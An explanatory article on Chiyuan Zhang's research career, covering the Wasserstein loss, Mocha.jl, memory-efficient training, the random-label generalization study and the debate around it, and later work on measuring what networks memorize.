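# Chiyuan Zhang: from an MIT doctorate with Tomaso Poggio to Google Research

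## Doctoral work at MIT: speech, the Wasserstein loss and Mocha.jl

Chiyuan Zhang is a machine-learning researcher who earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018, under the computational neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, and then worked at Google. His best-known work is a 2016 paper, with four co-authors, showing that neural networks can fit completely random labels. Much of his later research concerns what networks memorize from their training data and how this affects the privacy of the people in that data. As a student he worked on a wider range of subjects, including speech, seismic recordings, a new way to penalize wrong predictions, and software for training networks.

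### Some basic terms

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. Zhang (2015), in *Deep Learning and GPU Parallelization in Julia*, a guest lecture at MIT, explained this with spam filtering. A programmer can list words that mark an email as spam, but the list keeps growing and the rules become hard to maintain. The alternative is to collect emails that people have already labelled, choose a function with adjustable numbers (its parameters, written θ), and look for the parameters that make the average cost of its mistakes as small as possible:

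$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an email, $y_i$ its true label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's prediction, and $C$ the loss for predicting one thing when the other is true. In deep learning, $f_\theta$ is a neural network, a stack of layers in which each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input.

Nobody can solve directly for the best parameters of a large network. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly (the gradient), moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set, so each step takes little computation but is a little noisy.

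The goal is a filter that works on future emails rather than a low loss on the training emails, so researchers keep some labelled examples out of training. The training error is the share of training examples the model gets wrong, and the test error is the share of held-out examples it gets wrong. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data from the same source. A filter that gets 1% of its training emails wrong and 9% of new ones has a gap of eight percentage points.

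A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training set, such as one spammer's odd spelling or a mislabelled message. Learning these lowers the training error but leaves the test error unchanged or makes it worse. Techniques for reducing overfitting are called regularization. Some penalize large parameters, while another, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training.

### From Zhejiang to Poggio's group

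Zhang wrote his first papers at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. *Multi-task Vector Field Learning*, a 2012 paper he wrote with Lin, Yang and colleagues, lists him at the university's State Key Lab of CAD&CG. His blog, Free Mind, has a thesis template for Zhejiang's computer-science undergraduates from May 2009 and a post titled "Graduated" from June, which suggests that he also took his first degree there. His entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Chiyuan Zhang*, starts with a 2010 paper with Deng Cai and Xiaofei He on choosing informative features from unlabelled data. Xiaofei He co-wrote most of Zhang's later papers up to 2013, including work on image compression and on data with few labels. *Semi-supervised Regression via Parallel Field Regularization* (Lin, Zhang and He, 2011) deals with data with few labels. Many existing methods required only that predictions vary smoothly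 across the surface on which the data lie. The 2011 method uses a stricter, second-order smoothness condition, which pushes the prediction towards a linear function along that surface.

At MIT he joined Poggio's group, which studied human and machine perception together. His page at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) lists three 2014 papers on invariant representations of speech and music, all written with Poggio, Stephen Voinea, Georgios Evangelopoulos and Lorenzo Rosasco. The same word sounds different when spoken by a child or an adult, or at different speeds, and a recognizer that has to learn every variant separately needs many examples. An invariant representation is a description of the sound that stays the same under such changes. Pooling helps produce one. In the image version that Zhang described in his lecture, the network matches a pattern at many neighbouring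 positions and keeps only a summary of the match scores, so a small shift of the input barely changes the summary. The speech papers applied the idea to single speech sounds and whole words.

The seismic work had a more commercial purpose. Oil and gas companies look for faults, which are breaks in the rock along which layers have slipped, because faults can trap oil and gas. In 2014, Zhang, Charlie Frogner (a fellow student in Poggio's group), Mauricio Araya-Polo of Shell and D. Hohl published a paper on detecting faults automatically in seismic traces. Zhang (2018) included both lines of work in his thesis, *Deep learning and structured data*, and described them as ways of fitting deep learning to the structure of each problem.

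Outputs, like inputs, can have structure. A program that places a fault slightly off its true position has done better than one that misses it by a kilometre, but a loss based only on whether each position is right penalises both errors equally.

### The Wasserstein loss

In *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (2015), Frogner, Zhang and colleagues built a loss that takes such near misses into account. Frogner and Zhang contributed equally; the other authors were Hossein Mobahi, Araya-Polo and Poggio. Researchers already used the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, to compare images and clusters, but to the authors' knowledge nobody had trained a supervised model with it.

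Suppose there are $n$ possible labels. For a given image the model outputs a probability $h_i$ for each label $i$, and the truth is another distribution $y$. A distance matrix $M$ holds a number $M_{ij}$ for every pair of labels, small if they mean nearly the same thing. Now think of the predicted probability as piles of earth that someone has to move until they match the truth. A transport plan $T$ specifies how much to move from each label $i$ to each label $j$, and its price is amount times distance, added up. The Wasserstein loss is the price of the cheapest plan:

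$$W(h,y)=\min_{T\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}M_{ij}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_j T_{ij}=h_i,\quad \sum_i T_{ij}=y_j$$

The two conditions say that the plan moves exactly the probability that the model predicted and ends at exactly the true distribution.

The paper uses the example of Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, two nearly indistinguishable categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Suppose the distance between them is 0.1 and the distance from each to cat is 1. Given a photograph of a husky, two models both assign husky a probability of 0.6, but one assigns the other 0.4 to Eskimo dog and the second assigns it to cat. The usual log loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, so it is −ln 0.6 in both cases.

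| Prediction | Log loss | Wasserstein loss |
|---|---|---|
| husky 0.6, Eskimo dog 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| husky 0.6, cat 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |

This case is easy because there is only one correct label, so all the misplaced probability has to move there. Finding the minimum is harder when several labels are correct. If a photograph is tagged "water" and "boat", the probability that the model put on "river" could move to either, and the best choice depends on where the rest of the probability goes.

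That makes training computationally demanding. Gradient descent depends on how the loss changes when the model shifts a little probability onto label $i$. The exact answer comes from the dual of the first optimization problem, which assigns a number $\alpha_i$ to each predicted label and $\beta_j$ to each true one, and maximizes $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i + \sum_j \beta_j y_j$ subject to $\alpha_i+\beta_j\le M_{ij}$ for every pair. The optimal $\alpha$ is the gradient. But 1,000 labels mean a million constraints, one per pair, and training has to solve a problem of that size for every example at every step.

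Frogner and colleagues got round this with a trick that Marco Cuturi had published in 2013. Subtract from the transport cost a small multiple, $1/\lambda$, of the plan's entropy, a quantity that is larger the more evenly the plan spreads its movements. The smoothed problem has a single best plan, and that plan has a simple form:

$$T_{ij}=u_i\,G_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad G_{ij}=e^{-\lambda M_{ij}-1}$$

The distances determine the matrix $G$, so only the vectors $u$ and $v$ are unknown. With 1,000 labels, that means finding 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The Sinkhorn iteration first chooses $v$ so that the columns of $T$ add up to the ground truth, then chooses $u$ so that the rows add up to the prediction. The second step slightly changes the column sums, so the iteration repeats both steps until the vectors stop changing. The gradient for label $i$ is then $\log u_i/\lambda$ minus the average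 of that quantity over all labels. The larger $\lambda$ is, the closer the result comes to the exact Wasserstein loss. Later researchers sped up the computation further by replacing $G$ with a low-rank approximation, so that the work in each round grows roughly linearly with the number of labels instead of quadratically.

All this assumes that the prediction and the truth each add up to one, but often they do not. If the task is to mark which pixels of an image belong to a horse, the total depends on the size of the horse. For such unnormalized outputs, the paper replaced the two exact conditions on the plan with penalties that grow as the plan's row and column totals drift from the prediction and the truth. The best plan keeps the form $u_i G_{ij} v_j$, and the paper used a modified Sinkhorn iteration to search for it. The iteration converged in the authors' tests, and the number of rounds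 hardly depended on the number of labels, but they had no proof that it would always converge.

They did prove a guarantee about learning for normalized outputs. With high probability, the model with the lowest Wasserstein loss on $N$ training examples has an expected loss on new data that exceeds the best achievable by at most

$$32\,n\,C\,R_N + 2C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $C$ is the largest distance in the matrix, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure, and $R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the available models can match random plus and minus signs. As the training set grows, $R_N$ shrinks for common kinds of model and the bound tightens. How much it promises in practice is another matter. The loss can never exceed $C$, so with 1,000 labels the first term alone makes the bound empty unless $R_N$ is below 1/32,000, far less than one would expect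 from a few thousand examples. And for large neural networks the ability to match random labels turned out to be a problem in its own right, as Zhang's 2016 paper showed.

The first experiments were small. In one, the authors represented classes as points in a plane and randomly switched some training labels to nearby classes, to imitate the husky mix-up. The Wasserstein loss gave predictions closer to the truth than the log loss did at every level of noise. They also trained on handwritten digits, setting the distance between two digits to their numerical difference raised to a power $p$. With $p$ near zero, all wrong digits are equally bad, and the model put nearly all its probability on the right one. As $p$ rose, the probability spread to neighbouring digits. A poorly chosen distance matrix can therefore blur predictions that would otherwise be sharp.

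The main test used photographs from Flickr, whose users tag their own pictures. The authors chose 1,000 descriptive tags and two random sets of 10,000 images, one for training and one for testing. Distances between tags came from word2vec, a method that turns words into vectors so that words used in similar ways lie close together. The model was linear and used image features from an existing network. Since one user may write "river" where another writes "water", the authors scored predictions by how far the model's top tags were from the nearest tag the user had chosen.

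Adding the Wasserstein loss to the standard log loss gave the best results, better than the log loss alone. The combination also did better on a harder version of the data, from which the authors had removed redundant tags. For a street scene tagged "street", "parade" and "dragon", the combined model proposed "people", "protest" and "parade", while the model trained with the log loss alone proposed "music", "car" and "band".

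The comparison favours the Wasserstein loss from the start, because the score uses the same word distances that the loss trains on. The authors also reported AUC, a standard measure of how reliably a model ranks correct tags above incorrect ones, which ignores how close in meaning a wrong tag is. The mix that gave the best distance score put more weight on the Wasserstein loss than the mix that gave the best AUC. Beyond some point, then, making the mistakes more sensible lowered the AUC. That seems acceptable for suggesting photo tags, but less so where only the exact label is useful.

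### Mocha.jl

Alongside this research, Zhang wrote Mocha.jl, a deep-learning library for Julia, then a young programming language for scientific computing that came out of MIT. He announced the library on a Julia mailing list in November 2014, when its first version was a week old. That version already had the layers for a basic image network, SGD, and a penalty on large parameters. The second version added dropout and the ability to load models trained in Caffe.

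Caffe, a C++ library from Berkeley, was also the model for Mocha.jl's design. In *Mocha.jl*, a 2015 article for NVIDIA's developer site, Zhang argued that the separation of a network's structure from its computation was an underrated cause of deep learning's success. Each layer takes data from below and passes results up, and it needs no information about the layers around it. Specialists can therefore write fast code for each type of layer once, and everyone else can combine the layers freely.

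Mocha.jl users defined a network's layers in ordinary Julia code, whereas many libraries of the time used a configuration file. A short loop could therefore build a network with any number of hidden layers, and changing one variable could swap the function that each of them applied.

The same network could run on any of three backends, the parts of the library that do the actual arithmetic, and switching took one changed line:

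- The pure Julia backend ran wherever Julia ran, with nothing else to install, and was fast enough for small models and prototypes.
- The native extension used C++ for the slowest operations and was two to three times faster.
- The GPU backend used NVIDIA's libraries and graphics processors, and was 20 to 30 times faster than pure Julia, sometimes more, especially on larger models.

These are Zhang's own figures. The announcement had given a factor of about 20 for the GPU on MNIST, the standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.

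The library's demonstration program trains a network on MNIST and illustrates most of the basic terms. It uses 64 images per step for 10,000 steps, passing through the training set a little under eleven times, and applies a mild penalty to large parameters. Training pauses for what Zhang named coffee breaks. The program reports its progress every 100 steps, measures accuracy on the test images every 1,000, and saves a copy of the model every 5,000.

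On his MIT page, *Research Interest*, Zhang described Mocha.jl as the third most starred Julia package. (The page also lists YASnippet, a popular template tool he created for the Emacs editor.) He retired Mocha.jl in December 2018, explaining that its code, which dated from Julia's early days, had become "excessively old and primitive". By then, programmers could write GPU code and compute gradients automatically in Julia itself. Rebuilding Mocha.jl around these features would have taken considerable work, and good alternatives such as Flux.jl and Knet.jl existed.

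### MXNet and the memory problem

Zhang had started to move on from Mocha.jl much earlier. In the October 2015 lecture, he called it the most feature-complete option in Julia but taught the class with MXNet.jl, which he described as its successor. MXNet did the heavy computation in a C++ core that people working in Python, R or Julia could share, and it could spread training over several GPUs. dblp lists him as one of ten authors on the December 2015 paper that presented MXNet, and he describes himself on his own page as a core contributor.

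Larger networks also ran into a memory limit, which faster computation alone could not fix. To compute gradients, training runs the data forward through the layers and then works backward from the last layer to the first. The backward pass needs the output, or activation, of every layer, so programs usually keep all the activations in memory, and memory use grows in proportion to depth. In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016), Tianqi Chen, Bing Xu, Zhang and Carlos Guestrin saved memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them when needed.

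In a network of 100 layers whose activations are all the same size, ordinary training stores all 100 activations. The forward pass can instead keep only every tenth, from layers 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. The backward pass starts at the top and needs the activations of layers 91 to 99, so the program recomputes these nine from the stored activation of layer 90, uses them, and deletes them. It then does the same for layers 81 to 89, starting from layer 80, and continues down to the input. It never holds more than the ten stored activations and nine temporary ones, 19 instead of 100. In exchange, it computes 90 layers a second time, which is a little less than one extra forward pass.

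For a network of 100 layers, an interval of ten uses the least memory. With $n$ layers and a stored activation every $k$ layers, memory holds about $n/k + k$ activations, which is smallest when $k$ is the square root of $n$. A network of 10,000 layers would need about 200 activations at a time, so a network 100 times deeper needs only about ten times as much memory for activations.

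## The 2016 Google Brain internship and the random-label experiments

Zhang interned at Google Brain, one of Google's deep-learning research groups, in the summer of 2016. His project there became *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which he wrote with Samy Bengio and Moritz Hardt of Google Brain, Benjamin Recht of Berkeley and Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind.

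Successful networks of the time often had many more parameters than training examples. Models with that much freedom would be expected to overfit, yet good image networks had a small generalization gap. The standard explanations were that networks can learn a less varied set of functions than their number of parameters suggests, or that regularization steers training away from functions that generalize poorly. Zhang and his co-authors tested both explanations by training networks on data with random labels.

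### The random-label test

The random-label test adapts an old idea from statistics. Zhang and his coauthors replaced every label in a training set with a random one, then trained the same network on it with the same settings. A photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck", and it kept that label throughout training. Because no rule linked the pictures to the labels, the network could reach a low training error only by memorizing them. The researchers expected training to stall or at least slow down badly.

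They worked mainly with CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. They compared these versions:

- True labels: the original data.
- Partly corrupted labels: with probability $p$, a random class replaces an image's label.
- Random labels: a random class replaces every label.
- Shuffled pixels: one random rearrangement of the pixels, the same for all training and test images.
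- Random pixels: a different rearrangement for each image.
- Gaussian: random noise, with the same mean and variance as the real images, instead of pictures.

Inception, a convolutional network (one that detects the same small patterns all over an image), reached zero training error on every version, with no change to the learning rate or other settings. The next table gives accuracies in percent for a small Inception and three other networks, all trained without explicit regularization. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are networks with no special structure for images. Random guessing would be about 10% accurate.

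| Network | Parameters | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All four networks memorize random labels about equally well, but when trained on real labels, their accuracy on new pictures ranges from 51% to 86%. The larger MLP is less accurate than Inception despite having more parameters. So we can't predict how well a network will do on new pictures from its size or its ability to memorize.

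Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. The loss was slow to start falling, but then it fell fast. Random pixels and Gaussian noise were easier to fit than real photographs with random labels, probably because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do, so they are easier to label differently. With partly corrupted labels, the training error was zero at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily towards 90%. The networks still learned from the remaining correct labels and memorized the corrupted ones.

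ImageNet is a harder case, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network trained on ImageNet with random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training images and 0.11% on the test images, about what guessing would give. Zhang and his coauthors had not tuned any settings for the random labels.

### What regularization contributed

Regularization helped. With true labels on CIFAR10, Inception scored 89.05% when trained on randomly cropped images with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 85.75% without either. The difference was much larger on ImageNet, where it scored 77.84% with data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), dropout and weight decay, and 59.80% with none of them. With augmentation alone, it scored 72.95%.

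Zhang and his coauthors concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary for a small gap between training and test accuracy nor enough to guarantee one. There is strong evidence that it isn't enough. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception still memorized 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels, and on CIFAR10 weight decay prevented memorization in only one of the four networks, AlexNet. The claim that it isn't necessary is slightly overstated, because without regularization Inception's accuracy on ImageNet fell by 18 points and the gap was about 40 points. But its accuracy was still 59.80%, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, so most of its ability to generalize came from something other than these regularizers.

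### Why the standard bounds say nothing here

Statistical learning theory usually limits the generalization gap by a term that grows with the richness of the model class, the set of functions the network can represent. Rademacher complexity, which also appeared in the guarantee for the Wasserstein loss, is one measure of richness. For functions $f$ that answer +1 or −1, it is

$$R_N=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

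where each $\sigma_i$ is a random sign. The formula is in effect a random-label test with two labels, averaged over many draws. If some function matches nearly every draw perfectly, $R_N$ is close to 1. The bound then allows a gap of 100 percentage points, which was never in doubt.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. If a network can fit every possible labeling of the 50,000 training images, a VC bound for a training set of that size gives no useful guarantee either.

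SGD may reach only a much smaller class of functions than the network can represent, but the experiment shows that even this class is not simple. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical paper on this debate. If the class were simple, training and test error would be close on random labels too. Test error on random labels has to be about 90%, so training error would also have to be high, but it was zero.

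Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm, not the model class. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any single example, in any training set, hardly changes the trained model's loss on any input. Since this includes training sets with random labels, stability would guarantee a small gap on them, but the actual gap was 90 points. Hardt and Recht were arguing partly against their own earlier work. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, points out that both had worked on a paper that used uniform stability to explain why SGD generalizes. That analysis covered only a few passes over the data.

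Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) wrote in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that the 2016 paper had shown we might learn "nothing at all" about a network's test performance from its training performance.

### A small network that fits any labels

The experiments show that training finds networks that memorize. The authors also proved that such networks exist, and that they need not be large. For any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ numbers each, and any targets, a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters fits all the targets exactly:

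$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\max(a\cdot x-b_j,\,0)$$

The vector $a$ has $d$ entries and turns each input into a single number. There are $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$. A suitable $a$ gives all the inputs different numbers. Once these numbers are sorted, one threshold can go just below each. The input with the smallest number then activates only the first unit, the next activates the first two, and so on, so the weights can be found one at a time.

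Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2 and their targets are 1 and 0. Since $d=1$, $a$ can be 1, and the thresholds can be 0.5 and 1.5. Input 1 exceeds the first threshold by 0.5 and does not reach the second, so $0.5\,w_1=1$ and $w_1=2$. Input 2 exceeds the thresholds by 1.5 and 0.5, so $1.5\times 2+0.5\,w_2=0$ and $w_2=-6$. The network fits both points with five parameters. At input 3 it outputs $2\times 2.5-6\times 1.5=-4$, which is unrelated to any pattern in the data.

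Zhang and his co-authors cropped the CIFAR10 images to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 2,352 numbers per image. By this construction, 102,352 parameters are enough for a network to fit any labels on the 50,000 training images. The Inception network they trained had sixteen times as many parameters.

### Small-norm solutions in linear models

Zhang and his coauthors could not explain why training a deep network finds a solution that works on new data when countless solutions would fit the training data. They therefore looked at linear models, where part of the answer can be proved.

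Suppose a linear model has two weights and a single training example, with features (1, 2) and target 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly, as do infinitely many others. SGD starting from zero can only add multiples of the example's features, so its weights remain multiples of (1, 2), and it stops at (1, 2). This is the exact fit with the smallest norm, or length, about 2.2 compared with 5 for (5, 0). With more examples, SGD starting from zero still reaches the smallest-norm exact fit without any added penalty on large weights. "Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" calls this implicit regularization.

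Solutions of this kind can work well. Zhang and his colleagues used kernels, which amount to linear models with very many features, to fit the MNIST digits exactly, and got a test error of 1.2%. Adding regularization did not lower the error.

But Zhang and his coauthors called the small-norm explanation "only a very small piece of the generalization story". When they preprocessed the digits with wavelet filters, the test error halved to 0.6%, even though the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

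### The award and the dispute

Reviewers gave the paper scores of 10, 9 and 10, and the meta-review called it "groundbreaking work", according to Jason Hartford's slides on the paper. The schedule for the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Toulon marks the paper's 24 April talk "BEST PAPER AWARD". Two other papers received the same award.

Poggio, Zhang's supervisor at MIT, objected to the paper's claim that classical theory could not explain the results. When Zhang returned to MIT in March 2023 to give a talk, *Quantifying and Understanding Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Poggio introduced him with an "official apology" for having teased him about the paper. He had not changed his mind, though, and said to laughter that it had taken him six years but he had now proved that he was right. He also said that people should have known from a classical linear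 example that a model can fit its training data exactly and still generalize. Even so, he called the paper a milestone and "really important" because it had demonstrated this on real images with deep networks.

Poggio did not go through his proof in those remarks, so they settle little by themselves. The 2016 paper leaves room for a classical explanation. It rules out uniform stability but also cites weaker kinds of stability that take the data into account, some of them from Poggio's own earlier work. The random-label results do not refute these. Zhang and his co-authors complained that nobody had managed to get much use out of them.

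In 2017, Devansh Arpit and colleagues reported that during training, networks learn real patterns before they fit noise. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a 2026 overview, gives a plausible reason. Examples that share a pattern all push the network toward it at every step, whereas each random label pushes in a different direction and has to be learned separately. A network that can memorize everything may therefore still learn the general pattern first when there is one. The overview also notes that the VC bounds remain true but are much looser than they could be.

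The five authors stood by their argument in a March 2021 update in Communications of the ACM, titled *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They now presented the random-label test as a way to examine any proposed measure of generalization. A measure that comes out the same for true and random labels cannot explain why the generalization gap is small with true labels and huge with random ones. They were more cautious than critical about the classical guarantees, writing that the value of these guarantees, both for describing and for guiding practice, "remains debated".

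Andrew Gordon Wilson disagreed in a 2025 position paper called *Deep learning is not so mysterious or different*. Sterkenburg and colleagues report his view that the behaviour needs only a flexible class of models, a loss that requires a close fit, and a preference for simple solutions among those that fit. The behaviour is not specific to deep learning, since Wilson and Pavel Izmailov reproduced the random-label results in 2020 with Gaussian processes, an older statistical method.

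Wilson measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a model, and relies on what is essentially a textbook bound. If $K$ is the length of a model's description in bits, in a language chosen before seeing the data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{test error}-\text{training error}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

This bound does distinguish true labels from random ones. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that has memorized them cannot have a much shorter description. With $N=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is then above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as it should. A network trained on true labels might have a far shorter description. If 5,000 bits were enough, the gap would be at most 19 percentage points, however many parameters the network had.

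Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied with simplicity as an explanation. The classical theorems link generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models, while the newer accounts link it to the simplicity of the one model that training selects. The simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it, since a short description in one language may be long in another. A bound like Wilson's is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen language. That is an assumption about the data, and calling it Occam's razor (the rule that one should prefer simple explanations) does not justify it. One could try to justify it for a particular field. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for instance, argue that photographs have special statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

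Wilson seems right that the random-label results contradict no known theorem, and that some existing bounds can distinguish real labels from random ones. But his answer also depends on something about real photographs that random labels destroy. A narrower version of the 2016 argument still holds. The network and the training algorithm alone cannot explain the small gap with real labels, because both were the same when the gap was 90 points with random labels.

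### The thesis and two papers with DeepMind

Zhang's 2018 thesis, *Deep learning and structured data*, begins by discussing how generalization in deep learning departs from the conventional picture and proposing other ways to study it. The 150-page thesis then covers the seismic and auditory work, and finally software systems for deep learning, the field in which he had built Mocha.jl.

In the same year he extended the random-label test to reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Researchers in that field often scored agents on the same games they had trained on. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) used small mazes containing objects to collect and objects to avoid, and kept separate mazes for testing. Agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes all reached the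 best possible training reward. Their results on the test mazes differed widely, and those trained on only ten did badly.

Zhang and his coauthors then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random, so that an object worth collecting in one training maze could be worth avoiding in another. When the flip probability was one half, nothing an agent learned could help it in a new maze. Agents trained on only a few mazes still got near-perfect training rewards, so they had memorized which objects were good in each maze. Agents trained on 10,000 of the hardest mazes could no longer memorize everything, but they still did far better than an untrained agent.

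Researchers had tried to guard against overfitting by adding randomness to the game, for example by starting the agent in random places or sometimes repeating its last action. Neither precaution reliably prevented or exposed it in the mazes. The separate test mazes did expose it. They served as a held-out test set, which other branches of machine learning already used.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) took up a different subject, the ability to work out what others want and believe. Zhang was the only one of the six authors from Google Brain; the others were at DeepMind. Psychologists test theory of mind in children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the box" has not taken into account that Sally does not know about the move.

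ToMnet is a neural network that predicts what agents in small grid worlds will do next. One part summarizes an agent's behaviour in past episodes, a second summarizes its behaviour so far in the current one, and a third combines the two summaries into a prediction. In the simplest experiment, each agent moved at random with its own fixed probabilities, and after a few observations ToMnet's predictions were close to the best possible from that data. In a grid-world version of the Sally–Anne test, the agents could see only part of their surroundings, while ToMnet received the full state of the grid. It learned to predict that an agent would act on its outdated information, although nobody had programmed the idea of a false belief into it.

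## At Google Brain: measuring what networks memorize

Zhang had joined Google Brain as a researcher by September 2018, the year of his thesis. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) lists him there. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a model to make a mistake, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels. Most earlier research limited attackers to such small changes. Zhang and his five co-authors, who included Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain and Paul Christiano of OpenAI, wanted models that never make a confident mistake on any input, and they proposed a contest to test whether anyone could build one. Models had the easy task of telling birds from bicycles. A model could abstain when unsure, but it had to answer at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. Attackers could submit any picture. They won if human judges unanimously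 saw a bird where the model had confidently answered bicycle, or the reverse. The first model to go unbeaten for 90 days would earn half the prize money.

Zhang also kept working with Samy Bengio, his co-author on the random-label paper, on how networks with so many parameters generalize. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained networks and then reset one layer to its initial random values. In a small network trained on MNIST, only resetting the first layer did serious damage. In ResNet152, a very deep image network, resetting one typical block of layers raised the CIFAR10 error from 8.54% to just 8.74% on average. They called layers that they could reset with little harm "ambient" and the others "critical". A parameter count therefore exaggerates how much such a network has learned from its data. The network still needs some of its ambient layers, because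 ResNet152 did badly when they reset all of them together, although it coped when they reset a well-chosen half of its layers.

*Identity Crisis* (2020), which Zhang wrote with Bengio, Yoram Singer, Moritz Hardt and Michael Mozer, studied networks trained to copy a single image. Some learned to copy any image, while others produced the training image whatever the input was. Convolutional networks tended to learn to copy when they had few layers and to memorize when they had many. dblp also lists a 2019 study with Maithra Raghu, Jon Kleinberg and Bengio on transfer learning (reusing a network trained for one task to help with another) for medical imaging.

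### The long tail

In his 2023 talk at MIT, Zhang gave two reasons for studying memorization. The first was to understand generalization. He had asked a chatbot to do a simple calculation, and it gave the right answer along with the address of a website that had a page for every pair of numbers up to some limit. The chatbot might have worked out the answer or repeated it from its training data, and anyone who can't tell which may overrate its reasoning. The second reason was a practical concern about privacy and copyright. A language model can leak a Social Security number from its training data, and an image generator can copy a style that an artist spent years developing.

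Networks memorize in ordinary training as well as on random labels. They often fit 95% to 100% of the training set, including mislabeled pictures, which is overfitting on the classical view. In 2019 Vitaly Feldman, who worked at Google Brain before moving to Apple, proposed a reason why good learning algorithms still memorize.

Feldman's long-tail theory starts from the variety within each class. Most peacocks in ImageNet are the familiar blue ones, but a few are white. Suppose a data set has 1,000 rare kinds like this, each making up one photograph in 50,000. Together they account for 2% of all photographs, and a training set of 50,000 contains about one picture of each. A network that doesn't memorize its only white peacock will probably misclassify a white peacock in the test set. But an algorithm often can't tell from the training data alone whether an unusual picture is a white peacock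 or a different bird mislabelled "peacock", so to benefit from the rare correct examples, it has to memorize the mislabelled ones too.

Feldman proved this for an abstract model in which the frequencies of the subpopulations follow a long-tailed distribution and a learner can't do well on a subpopulation without an example from it. Zhang and Feldman then tested whether the same holds for real photographs by measuring which training examples networks memorize and whether test accuracy depends on them.

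### The memorization and influence scores

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used one formula for both. The influence of a training example $i$ on any example $z$ is

$$\text{infl}(i\to z)=\Pr[\,z\text{ correct}\mid i\text{ in training}\,]-\Pr[\,z\text{ correct}\mid i\text{ left out}\,]$$

where the probabilities cover the randomness of training. The memorization score of $i$ is its influence on itself. A typical blue peacock scores near zero, since a network can recognize it from the other peacocks. An image with a random label in a ten-class data set scores about 0.9, because a network that memorizes it is always right and one that never trained on it is right about 10% of the time.

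Leaving out one example at a time is impractical because estimating each score to within about 0.1 takes around 100 training runs per example, or five million runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Each model then serves as a "with" model for the images in its subset and a "without" model for the rest, so one collection of models gives scores for the whole training set.

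For example, out of 2,000 such models, about 1,400 trained on a given image. If 1,330 of those classify it correctly (95%) and 120 of the other 600 do (20%), the image's memorization score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, with a random error of about 0.02. Comparing the same two groups' accuracy on a test image instead gives the training image's influence on that test image.

This score differs slightly from the one obtained by removing a single image from the full training set. With 30% of the data missing, some images that have a few similar ones in the full set will look rarer than they are. A larger subset would reduce the problem, but fewer models would be trained without each image.

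Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images, more than a third, scored above 0.25. High-scoring images included unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, the mixture Feldman's theory predicts.

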